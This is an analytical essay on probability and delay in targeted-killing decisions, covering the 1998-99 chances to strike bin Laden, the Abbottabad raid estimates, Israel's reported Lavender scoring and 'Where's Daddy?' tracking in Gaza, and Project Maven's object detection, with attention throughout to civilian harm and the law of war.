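In August 1998 al-Qaida bombed two American embassies in East Africa. After President Bill Clinton retaliated with cruise missiles, bin Laden began changing where he slept, often and unpredictably. The CIA relied heavily on a group of Afghan tribesmen to report where he was, and ships in the Arabian Sea could fire within a few hours of receiving a location. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 2001, describes three occasions on which officials considered a strike and held back:

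| | December 1998 | February 1999 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Governor's residence, Kandahar | Desert hunting camp south of Kandahar | In and around Kandahar |
| Reliability of the intelligence | "Only half reliable", in a White House official's later summary | Detailed, but without a precise location for bin Laden's quarters | Detailed, but reportedly only 50-50 in the CIA director's view |
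| Feared casualties | From about 100 to perhaps 300 bystanders | No figure given; possibly an Emirati prince or other officials | No figure given |
| Time available | One night | About three days from the start of military preparations | Five days and nights |
| Reason for holding back | Doubts about the source, hours since the last sighting, and danger to bystanders and a mosque | Danger to the Emiratis and doubts about the intelligence | Doubts about the intelligence and danger to bystanders, though participants disagree |

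On 20 December, Gary Schroen, a CIA officer in the field, urged Washington to "hit him tonight" because there might not be another chance. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded US forces in the region, predicted that a strike would kill or wound well over 200 bystanders. The senior intelligence officer on the Joint Staff expected about half as many.

A strike would have hurt those people whether or not bin Laden was in the building. If "half reliable" meant a 50 per cent chance that he was there, Zinni's figure implied about 400 casualties for every such strike that killed him. The last sighting was a few hours old. If there was an 80 per cent chance that he had stayed put since then, the chance of hitting him fell to 40 per cent, and the expected casualties per successful strike rose to 500. An armed drone could have watched the building until launch, but the United States did not begin firing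 missiles from drones until 2001.

Officials learned something by waiting. By 12 January, the CIA trusted the tribesmen's reports more than it had on 20 December, according to Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator.

In February the tribesmen reported that bin Laden was near a hunting camp used by visitors from the United Arab Emirates. Technical intelligence confirmed the camp's location and showed an official Emirati aircraft nearby. Clarke told the Commission that the intelligence was dubious, while Schroen considered it very reliable. They may have been judging different things, since the technical evidence located the camp but not bin Laden. Bin Laden had apparently left by 12 February.

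The military stayed ready in case he came back. On 7 March Clarke telephoned an Emirati official to complain about possible contacts with bin Laden, and less than a week later the camp was gone. CIA officers were furious because they thought they had lost a place to target him as a result of the call. If they were right, anyone forecasting bin Laden's return had to consider what American officials might do in the meantime.

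Participants disagree most about the opportunity in May. Working-level officials remember detailed reports from several sources, and one senior military officer called the opportunity "a fat pitch, a home run". George Tenet, the CIA director, remembers a single uncorroborated source. CIA managers told their staff that the military had doubted the intelligence, but the officer recalled that the Pentagon was willing to fire, and that Clarke had told him Tenet put the chance of the intelligence being accurate at 50-50. Tenet apparently missed the crucial meeting, where his deputy, John Gordon, remembers saying that the intelligence was about as good as it could get.

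If all these memories are accurate, the CIA's director and deputy director gave quite different impressions of the same evidence. A written estimate with a named author would have exposed the disagreement before the decision.

### Judging the decisions without hindsight

In December 1998, the United States decided not to fire missiles at bin Laden. Later intelligence indicated that he had left his room before they could have arrived. A strike would probably have missed him and killed or wounded many bystanders, so that decision does not appear to have been a mistake, even though his followers killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001.

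Judged by results, caution was therefore right in December but looks wrong in May, although officials reportedly gave the intelligence about the same odds both times. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) warn against judging decisions by their results. A decision is good if it makes sense given the decision-maker's options, information and aims at the time, even if it turns out badly.

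The Joint Staff's deputy director for operations applied this principle when he told the 9/11 Commission that the December strike was "a shot we should have taken", even though he believed it would have missed. Someone who thinks he gave too little weight to the bystanders can still accept the principle.

By the same standard, the May decision is harder to defend. Officials had five days of detailed reports, and the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit complained at the time that they had passed up three chances in 36 hours. One explanation the Commission offers for their caution is that faulty intelligence had just led the United States to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. The bombing was a good reason to check the source again, but it did not make this source less reliable. Without a published casualty estimate for May, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger to bystanders was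 enough to rule out a strike.

### The man in the courtyard

In 2010 the CIA believed that a Pakistani man was bin Laden's courier and followed him to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. A family there rarely went out, and a tall man walked around the grounds for exercise. Analysts called him "the Pacer" but never identified him. They had a household, a routine and a suspect, as they did with Ayman al-Zawahiri in Kabul eleven years later. But Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the compound might instead have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or some other wealthy recluse.

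President Barack Obama's advisers gave him widely varying probabilities that the man was bin Laden. Friedman and Zeckhauser collect several of these estimates from Mark Bowden's book *The Finish*. The Council on Foreign Relations reports CIA director Leon Panetta's estimate. Admiral William McRaven, who planned the raid, described the findings of a separate review in an interview with CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal.

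| Source of the estimate | Chance that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team pursuing him | 95% |
| Most of the advisers at a meeting in March 2011 | About 80% |
| Leon Panetta | 60–80% |
| Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director | 60% |
| Separate review led by Michael Leiter | 40–60% |
| Lowest estimates reported | 30 or 40% |

Obama had asked Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, to test the CIA's case. When McRaven heard Leiter put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 40 per cent, he thought the president would call off the mission. In Bob Woodward's account, quoted by emptywheel (2011), Leiter answered a similar worry by saying that the lead was "38 percent better than we have ever had before".

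Leiter's reply showed how the lead compared with the alternatives, which the percentage alone could not. In late 1999 the CIA had rated its chances of capturing bin Laden through Pakistani, Uzbek or Afghan partners at no more than 15 per cent. It thought American special forces had a 95 per cent chance of success if deployed, but saw less than a 5 per cent chance that anyone would deploy them. By that standard, a 40 per cent chance that the man was bin Laden was a remarkable opportunity, though he was still more likely to be someone else.

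### Combining the estimates

Obama complained that his advisers' probabilities "disguised uncertainty" instead of giving him useful information. He told CBS in May 2011 that it had been "a 55/45 situation", according to The Washington Times. In CNN's *We Got Him* (2016), he put the odds at "probably 50/50".

Friedman and Zeckhauser trace differences like these to people's starting assumptions, information and methods. On Abbottabad, the advisers had mostly the same information. Morell had taken part in the debate over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, which made him wary of drawing conclusions from partial evidence. The CIA team leader had helped to build the case, and may also have given a high estimate to persuade Obama to act.

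Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend averaging the estimates, with more weight given to the more credible ones. They explain the method with two urns of marbles, one in which 40 per cent are red and another in which 80 per cent are. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60 per cent chance of getting a red one. Likewise, someone who finds estimates of 40 and 80 per cent equally believable should act as if the probability is 60 per cent. If the higher estimate is twice as credible, the probability to use is 67 per cent.

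The estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent have a simple average of 69. To reach 50, Obama would have had to give the lowest estimate about 74 per cent of the weight and split the rest equally among the other three. By saying "fifty-fifty", he therefore discarded most of the information in the more confident advisers' estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that people often retreat to 50 per cent when a problem is complicated, or lower a probability because they fear being wrong. An approver should account for that fear when weighing the consequences of an error, but if he also lowers the probability, he counts it twice.

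In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economist John Kay takes Obama's "fifty-fifty" to mean that the president had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that he was estimating a probability. Obama's complaint about disguised uncertainty fits that reading, but his later references to "the odds" sound more like an estimate. "Fifty-fifty" was a poor way to record how sure Obama was, because what he meant by it is still disputed.

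Friedman and Zeckhauser also argue that the lowest estimate deserved less weight because it came from a team told to be sceptical. Their argument holds if the team's job was to make the best case against the CIA. But McRaven remembers Leiter's task as partly a review, and if Leiter's team was giving its honest opinion, discounting it would have defeated the purpose of asking. Anyone who commissions a second opinion needs to decide beforehand whether the team should argue one side or estimate the truth.

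Averaging also fails when people hold different pieces of evidence. In another of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts start out believing there is a 5 per cent chance that one country will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and raises his estimate to 30 per cent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises hers to 40. The average is 35, but an analyst who knew both facts should give a higher estimate than either of theirs. If the facts are independent, the combined probability is about 84 per cent. Staff should therefore make sure that everyone has seen the same evidence before averaging their estimates.

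In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that the clearest briefing would have given Obama one weighted average and a separate statement of confidence. Stating confidence is difficult because analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define it, as *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) acknowledges. Friedman and Zeckhauser's earlier article proposes stating how much new information might change an estimate, which they call its "responsiveness". An estimate based on weak evidence may still be unlikely to change if analysts cannot get better evidence.

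### A drone or a raid

Some of Obama's advisers wanted another month or two to gather intelligence. Others debated how to attack. According to a participant quoted by History, Obama ruled out heavy bombing because he feared killing women and children.

General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed firing a small new guided munition from a drone while the Pacer was outside. He said it could hit one person without damaging anything nearby, according to NDTV's (2012) account of Bowden's book. Time's *How It Went Down* instead describes a plan to fire Hellfire missiles from a Predator drone. Peter Bergen's account, reported by Dawn, is closer to Bowden's, and adds that Defense Secretary Robert Gates also favoured the small weapon, while opponents argued that it might miss or that nobody could prove it had killed bin Laden.

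Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to have bin Laden's body. Without it, he said in an interview quoted in Perry's *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*, al-Qaida could have claimed forever that the Americans had killed the wrong man. The Biden administration accepted that risk when it killed al-Zawahiri in 2022.

The raid also let the Americans do some of their checking after they arrived. A missile would have killed the man in the courtyard whoever he was, but troops could look at him first and bring him back. After the raid McRaven compared the dead man's face with photographs and had a SEAL just over six feet tall lie beside the body to judge its height. He said that on earlier missions troops had reported getting their man and then found that they had someone who only looked like him.

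A mistaken raid would still have done harm. McRaven planned to carry out the assault in much the same way whether or not bin Laden was there, so if an innocent family had lived in the house, armed men would have broken into their home at night. The troops could also have died or ended up fighting Pakistani forces. Obama accepted these risks and approved the raid on 29 April. The SEALs killed bin Laden early on 2 May, local time.

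### What waiting is worth

A simple scoring system shows how confidence and delay interact. Suppose that killing the right man from the air scores +10, killing the wrong man scores −20, and losing the target scores 0. The figures are invented and leave out bystanders. If *p* is the probability that he is the right man, a strike now is worth:

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*)

At 70 per cent, that is 7 − 6, or 1. Now suppose that waiting would prove who he is, but carries a chance *L* of losing him. Forces would strike only if the proof showed that he was the right man, so waiting is worth:

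10*p*(1 − *L*)

With no risk of losing him, waiting at 70 per cent is worth 7, far more than striking at once. It remains the better choice unless *L* exceeds 6/7, or about 86 per cent. The limit falls quickly as confidence rises:

| Confidence that he is the right man | Value of striking now | Value of waiting if he stays | Waiting is better unless the chance of losing him exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
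| 50% | −5 | 5 | No limit |
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 86% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 11% |

At 50 per cent confidence, a strike does more harm than good on these scores, so warnings that the target may escape cannot justify it. Such warnings matter much more at 95 per cent, when waiting would remove only a small chance of error.

A score of 0 for an escape may be too high, since a man who gets away might organise another attack. If the right man's escape scores −10 instead, the limit drops from 86 to 43 per cent at 70 per cent confidence, and from 11 to about 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

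The calculation also assumes that waiting brings proof, which it often doesn't. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe three hypothetical forecasts of what analysts might learn about Abbottabad in a month, each starting from 70 per cent. Scored in the same way, with an escape back at 0, they give quite different limits:

| What a month's wait might bring | Value of waiting if he stays | Waiting is better unless the chance of losing him exceeds |
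|---|---|---|
| Equal chances that the estimate becomes 60%, 70% or 80% | 1.7 | 40% |
| 75% chance that it rises to 80%, 20% that it falls to 50%, 5% that analysts rule him out | 3 | 67% |
| 35% chance of proof that it is him, 15% of proof that it is not, 50% of no change | 4 | 75% |
| Certain proof either way | 7 | 86% |

Even the least informative month of waiting has some value, because 70 per cent is close to the threshold of about 67 per cent below which a strike is not worthwhile. If the estimate fell to 60, forces would hold fire and avoid a strike that was not worthwhile. At 95 per cent, a shift of a few points would not change the decision, so waiting for it would be pointless. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) argues similarly that when software reports its own confidence, the figures need to be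 accurate mainly near the level at which the user's decision would change.

In 2011 Obama's advisers had little prospect of proving soon that they had found bin Laden. Nicholas Rasmussen, a White House counterterrorism official at the time, told CTC Sentinel that Panetta had said the intelligence probably would not improve in the near term. McRaven also had a deadline, because rising temperatures would make the helicopters unsafe after about mid-May and the weather would not be cool enough again for another four months.

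Officials also feared a leak. Obama told CNN that bin Laden might slip away and not reappear for years. The government was not watching the compound around the clock and did not know what lay beneath it. Preparing for the raid increased the risk of a leak, because pilots, analysts and SEALs had to be told the secret before they could rehearse.

No published account gives a probability of losing bin Laden during a delay. If waiting until September would have changed the estimate only slightly, as in the first forecast, the limit on that risk for an air strike was 40 per cent. A risk of about 12 per cent a month would add up to 40 per cent over four months. Bin Laden appeared settled in Abbottabad, which was a reason to assume a lower risk, but the number of people who knew about him was growing.

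The scores also help explain how Obama could reject a missile strike but approve a raid when he thought the odds were even. If troops could usually recognise the wrong man before killing him, a mistaken raid might score −5 instead of −20. At 50 per cent confidence, the raid would then be worth 2.5 and the missile −5. Obama also had to consider the danger to the troops and the risk of a clash with Pakistan, which these scores omit.

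### Objections to scoring lives

Many people will reject the idea that an innocent man's death can go on the same scale as a successful strike. Nobody has the authority to decide that his life is worth exactly two dead terrorists, and the people who choose the scores will not suffer the consequences of a mistake. The scores can also produce monstrous results. If killing bin Laden scored 100 instead of 10, a strike would be worthwhile at any probability above 17 per cent, so forces would need less certainty to strike the world's most wanted man than to strike anyone else.

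The law of war, as written, does not let a commander accept a less certain identification because the target is valuable. Additional Protocol I's presumption of civilian status has no exception for important targets. A target's importance counts when a commander weighs expected harm to bystanders, but it does not make an unidentified man a combatant. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual lets the expected advantage affect what a commander can reasonably believe, but it also requires the belief to be honest, and a 17 per cent chance could hardly support such a belief.

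The legal question at Abbottabad was whether the Pacer was a lawful target, which did not depend entirely on whether he was bin Laden. Another al-Qaida commander might still have been a lawful target, but a wealthy recluse would have been a civilian. An estimate of 69 per cent that he was bin Laden leaves 31 per cent for all the other possibilities, and a lawyer would need to know how much of that was the chance that he was a civilian.

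The best defence of the scores is that officials make such comparisons anyway. A general who fires because the target may escape has decided that the risk of an error is worth taking, even if he never writes down a number. Writing the number down lets others challenge it. But the calculation cannot replace the legal test, which should come first. The fear of losing a man does not permit a strike if the staff have not established that he is a lawful target. Even when they have, the calculation can show that it is better to wait.

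### Making a claim of urgency precise

"We may lose him" could describe a 5 per cent chance or a 90 per cent chance, over an hour or a year. Someone who says it should also state:

- what will be lost: sight of the man for a night, the only lead to him, or the lives of people he is about to attack
- by when, and what sets the deadline
- how likely the loss is, and what evidence supports that estimate
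- whether another chance is expected, and how good it is likely to be

McRaven's weather deadline met most of these requirements, with a date, a physical cause and a forecast of when the helicopters could fly again. The fear of a leak was just as reasonable but had none of these. Officials could have made this concern more useful by estimating the risk of a leak for each month of delay and explaining how it would grow as more people learned the secret.

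The staff should revise the deadline when new information arrives. In Kabul in 2021, the strike cell fired minutes after the car parked, despite a report that the expected attack had been postponed to the next day.

The prospect of another chance can change the decision. At 95 per cent confidence, waiting scores better than striking only if the chance of losing the man is below about 11 per cent. If there is a 50 per cent chance of finding him again in equally good conditions after losing him, that limit rises to 21 per cent. In December 1998 Schroen warned that there might not be another chance at bin Laden, but officials had two more within five months. After they let the second of these pass in May 1999, they did not actively consider another missile strike against him until September 2001.

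## A machine's score for suspicion: Lavender

Lavender, an Israeli military computer system, reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. In the autumn of 2023, officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each person the system had marked as a probable junior militant. By comparison, Barack Obama's advisers spent months debating whether the man in Abbottabad was Osama bin Laden. The account of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The Israeli military disputes much of it.

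### Scoring a population

In earlier wars, Israel had bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence against the man, find his address and work out when he was there. After Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. It did not know who most of the junior members were, because it had not routinely tracked them.

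The army used Lavender to find suspected militants. Its data scientists trained the system on information about known militants, and the system then searched surveillance records on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for others with similar characteristics. No full list of those characteristics is public. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, recommends a similar machine and gives examples of characteristics it could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people in a devastated territory may change phones and addresses simply to survive.

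At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name.

The officers said the only remaining identity check for a junior suspect was to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., did this by listening to a voice for about 20 seconds. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

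This check catches very few mistakes. Suppose 100 marked people include ten who are not militants, and two of those ten are women. Listening to their voices removes the two women and leaves eight innocent men among 98 names. The check also misses the error that B. said was the most common, where a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. American forces made a similar mistake in Takhar, when they followed a SIM card to the wrong person.

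B. still defended the system because he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His concern was reasonable, since grief and fear can distort judgement, as the Kabul strike showed. But a flaw in the scoring affects everyone in Gaza with the same job or habits, not only the people whose cases one soldier handles.

### The military's account

In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. It denied that the database was a list of people eligible for attack, and that the military used any artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify every target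 independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said his staff ranked the results and chose a threshold. He added that people made the final decisions. The army first used that system in 2021, and it may not have been Lavender.

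The other denials mostly concern what the rules require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate, because the rules can require an independent examination that an officer under pressure finishes in 20 seconds. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, finds that the evidence suggests the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but notes that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

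### What "90 per cent accurate" leaves out

The checkers sampled names that Lavender had marked, so their figure is the share of marked people who belonged to Hamas. Unlike SKYNET's false positive rate, this share already reflects how rare militants are in the population. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were not members. It does not measure how many militants the system missed.

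Even that number is uncertain, because it comes from a sample of several hundred. If the staff checked 300 names and 270 were right, the true error rate could plausibly be about 7 to 13 per cent, or 2,400 to 5,000 people. The sample also dates from the first weeks of the war. One officer said people in Gaza changed phones all the time as the fighting went on, and lent or lost them, so the error rate probably rose after the check.

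The accuracy figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have recorded a civil defence worker on the list as a correct identification. Suppose a tenth of the people they counted as correct were police officers or civil defence workers, who are normally civilians under the law of war. Fighters would then make up 81 per cent of the list, and about 7,000 people on it would be civilians.

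The checkers may also have judged each name from the phone records that produced its score, in which case their check was not independent. The army has not published the check.

### Lowering the threshold

Someone has to decide how high a score makes a person a target. B. said that commanders constantly demanded more targets, and that on days when there were too few, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to flag civil defence staff and police officers.

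These invented figures show what happens as the threshold falls:

| Lowest score that marks someone | People marked | Militants | Civilians | Civilians as a share of the list | Civilians as a share of the names just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,600 | 400 | 4% | – |
| 80 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 16% |
| 70 | 40,000 | 28,000 | 12,000 | 30% | 50% |

Each time commanders lower the threshold, the list gains more militants, so they can truthfully report progress. But the people with the highest scores are already on the list, and the new names come from a group with many more civilians. If staff tested the system at a threshold of 80, they would find it 90 per cent accurate. If commanders then lowered the threshold to 70 for a day, half of the new names would be civilians, but officers might still believe that nine in ten were militants.

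If someone lowered the threshold, the software would still rank people exactly as before, so that person would be responsible for the extra errors. An approver needs the error rate for people with scores close to the suspect's, because the average for the whole list makes a borderline case look stronger than it is.

Later testimony gives a higher error rate. *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, features 24 anonymous Israeli military personnel. One puts Lavender's margin of error at 15 per cent and claims that it attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members, according to The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*. A lower threshold would produce a longer list with more errors, but the two sets of figures may not measure the same thing, because one person may have several phones.

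### "Where's Daddy?"

To locate people on the list for air strikes, officers entered their names into tracking programs. One of these, called "Where's Daddy?", followed thousands of people at once and sent an alert when a targeted man appeared to have entered his family home. An officer then marked the house for bombing. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

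The officers said they struck the men at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. They agreed with the military that Hamas often operates from civilian areas, but said these houses were not being used for fighting. One officer described a typical case as one militant with ten civilians, most of them women and children.

His example makes it possible to compare the harm caused by wrong names with the harm caused by striking at home. The table assumes that a strike kills everyone present:

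| Circumstances | Militants killed in 100 strikes | Civilians killed | Civilians killed for each militant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man is alone outdoors, and 90% of identifications are right | 90 | 10 | 0.1 |
| He is at home with ten relatives, and 90% are right | 90 | 1,010 | 11 |
| He is at home with ten relatives, and every identification is right | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 90% are right, but one man in five has gone out and left his phone with his ten relatives | 72 | 1,008 | 14 |

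Perfect identification would reduce civilian deaths per militant only from about 11 to 10. Waiting until the target was alone would prevent almost all of these deaths. In these strikes, attacking families' homes would therefore do far more harm than the system's errors. By contrast, the CIA chose to kill Ayman al-Zawahiri on a balcony, away from his relatives.

Israeli soldiers say that what the last row describes has happened. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports that one interviewee in the film *NAZA* recalls the bombing of an apartment where a man had left his phone when he went out. The strike killed his two young daughters, who were at home. Another interviewee claims that one night's strikes on several Hamas company commanders killed their families while the commanders were out fighting. According to WBOI's review of the film, *Cloaked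 in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), "Where's Daddy?" uses children's words to confirm that their father is home. That would be better evidence than a phone's location, but it would also show that a child is in the house.

Waiting for each man to be alone would have taken many more hours of surveillance, and some of the men would have kept fighting Israeli troops in the meantime. The case for not waiting is strongest for a commander directing a battle, and much weaker for the junior members whom one of the officers called "garbage targets" because they mattered little to the fighting.

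### Civilian limits by rank

In the first weeks of the war, two of the officers said, the army allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after the first week, which made it hard to bomb a house with the whole family at home, and that it later rose again. For strikes on battalion and brigade commanders, the army sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. One source said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's brigade in central Gaza.

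Other evidence supports the lower figures. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* summarises a separate investigation based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The investigation traced the change to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, which let mid-ranking officers approve a strike on low-ranking fighters even if it risked killing up to 20 civilians.

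The military acknowledges using numerical thresholds but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that he still had to judge whether the harm would be excessive. It denies, in JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*, that strikes expected to stay below a threshold received automatic approval. As the military describes them, the thresholds worked like the American cut-off value. But an officer who served in a target operations room said that nobody weighed the harm case by case, and that "the principle of proportionality did not exist" in practice. The American thresholds were also much lower for junior targets. A US general who helped run the air war against Islamic State said the threshold for a low-level commander was typically zero.

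The rule, as the officers described it, limited civilian deaths per strike but not in total. With 37,000 targets and up to 20 civilians for each, it could in principle have permitted 740,000 civilian deaths, about a third of Gaza's population. The army killed far fewer, but nothing in the rule would have prevented that many deaths. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the law of war examines attacks one at a time, which reveals almost nothing about the overall result when an army produces targets by the thousand. He regards the campaign as genocide and the software as what made it possible on such a scale. The military denies having had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

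The limits also depended on knowing who was in the house. B. said that in the first week staff "didn't really count people" because they could not tell who was at home. Later, according to +972 Magazine, software estimated the number of civilians in each house, often inaccurately.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers and journalists have learned more about how Israeli forces approved strikes than about how Lavender calculates a score. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (September 2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that found Lavender violates the law of war. That finding would be much harder to defend if analysts had verified every name, as the military says they did.

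*NAZA* added witnesses, but many of its claims are difficult to check. The Times of Israel criticises the film for giving no dates or places for several strikes and rarely explaining its speakers' jobs. The most serious allegation, that commanders approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians, comes from one interviewee, and the military denies ever planning anything close to it. The military also says that intelligence staff usually saw only the early stages of planning and could mistake a first estimate for a decision. According to an opinion piece in The Jewish Chronicle, *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, the Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some witnesses were involved in final authorisation. The film-makers say they compared the testimony with classified documents. Abraham also wrote the 2024 investigation, so the film is only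 partly independent confirmation of it.

The number of dead is less disputed. By February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000, and Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a total of about 70,000. Senior Israeli officers estimate that two to three civilians died for every militant, which would make civilians 67 to 75 per cent of the dead. If the total is 73,000, the figure given in the film, about 49,000 to 55,000 civilians died.

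These figures cover the whole war, including strikes on senior commanders and ground fighting, so they do not measure Lavender's accuracy. It is also unclear how many strikes began with a Lavender score. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the army reportedly approved the automatic use of the list about two weeks into the war. Another remembered officers adding tens of thousands of marked people to the tracking systems some weeks later.

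### What a reviewer would need in order to reject a name

A reviewer who sees only a person's score and hears their voice has grounds to reject the target only if the voice is a woman's. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that users of such software must be able to understand and challenge its output, compare it with another source, and have time to deliberate. It considers that relying on a single output to decide whether someone is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the law.

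Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional example produced with the AI Now Institute, shows how much evidence a score can summarise. Software gives a man called Christo seven out of ten, just enough to class him as an enemy fighter. The score is based on machine-translated social media posts, online connections to enemy soldiers, six phone calls to them and three trips near a military base. The analyst, who has three minutes and cannot check the translations, skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score.

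For a Lavender target, a usable file would need at least the items below. The times are rough guesses and assume that someone has already assembled the material:

| What the reviewer sees | What could justify rejecting the name | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| The score, that day's threshold, and the error rate for similar scores | He barely passed, and many people with his score are civilians | 1 minute |
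| The characteristics that raised the score, with the original records | He changed phones and addresses because he was displaced | 4 minutes |
| Who last confirmed that he uses the phone, and when | The phone may now belong to his brother | 2 minutes |
| His job and supposed role, from a source that does not depend on the phone | He is a police officer, or left Hamas years ago | 5 minutes |
| Evidence that he is not a fighter | He works regular shifts at a hospital | 3 minutes |

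That comes to 15 minutes, or 45 times as long as B. spent. Following up a doubt could take hours or days.

One officer argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 9,250 hours at 15 minutes each. A team of 100 analysts working ten hours a day could finish the longer check in just over nine days. Finding that many qualified analysts during a war would have been difficult, but nine days is short compared with the months that American officials spent on bin Laden. The army could have struck fewer people if it could not spare the analysts.

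### Bombs and drones

In most of the strikes the officers described, aircraft dropped bombs. Three of the officers said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save more expensive weapons, and that these bombs usually destroyed the whole house. The military replies that the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided. US intelligence reportedly estimated in December 2023 that about 45 per cent of the munitions dropped on Gaza were unguided. All three statements can be true, since the officers were talking only about junior targets.

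A drone could have prevented some of these deaths. It can watch a house before a strike and may show that the marked man has left or that children have come home. It can also carry a smaller weapon and follow the man until he is alone. But no air force could keep a drone over each of 37,000 people, so with a list that long it would again rely on quick checks and phone alerts.

A drone cannot correct a mistake in the score either. In Airwars' story, commanders send a drone only after the analyst has accepted that Christo is an enemy fighter. When its camera shows people loading crates into trucks, the analyst takes the crates for weapons and urgently recommends a strike. The Kabul strike cell made the same kind of inference about Zemari Ahmadi's water containers. A high score would give a drone crew more reason to see a militant, so the crew needs to know how often people with that score turn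 out to be civilians.

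## AI detections and out-of-date records: Project Maven

Lavender searched records for suspicious people. Project Maven, a US military programme, began in April 2017 with the narrower task of finding objects in drone video. The name now also covers the Maven Smart System, software that commanders use to plan strikes. Its map can show both a vehicle that a drone filmed a minute ago and a building whose record is years out of date.

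### What the software detects

Computer vision software recognises objects in images. Developers train it on pictures in which people have marked and labelled the objects. It then picks out similar shapes in new video and labels each one, for instance as a vehicle or a person, usually with a score for how good the match is. Developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published jointly by Airwars and The Intercept.

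Some labels carry military information, because an object such as a tank almost certainly belongs to an armed force. But farmers and fighters may drive the same kind of van, and the software is equally likely to detect it whoever is inside. The detection therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it provides no evidence about whether the occupants are fighters. If 5 per cent of the vehicles on a road carry fighters, the chance that a newly detected one does is still 5 per cent.

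The public figures on Maven's accuracy are old and incomplete. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, says Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Military Times gives no human rate for those conditions, and it does not explain whether the errors include missed objects, wrong labels or both. The models may have improved since 2024.

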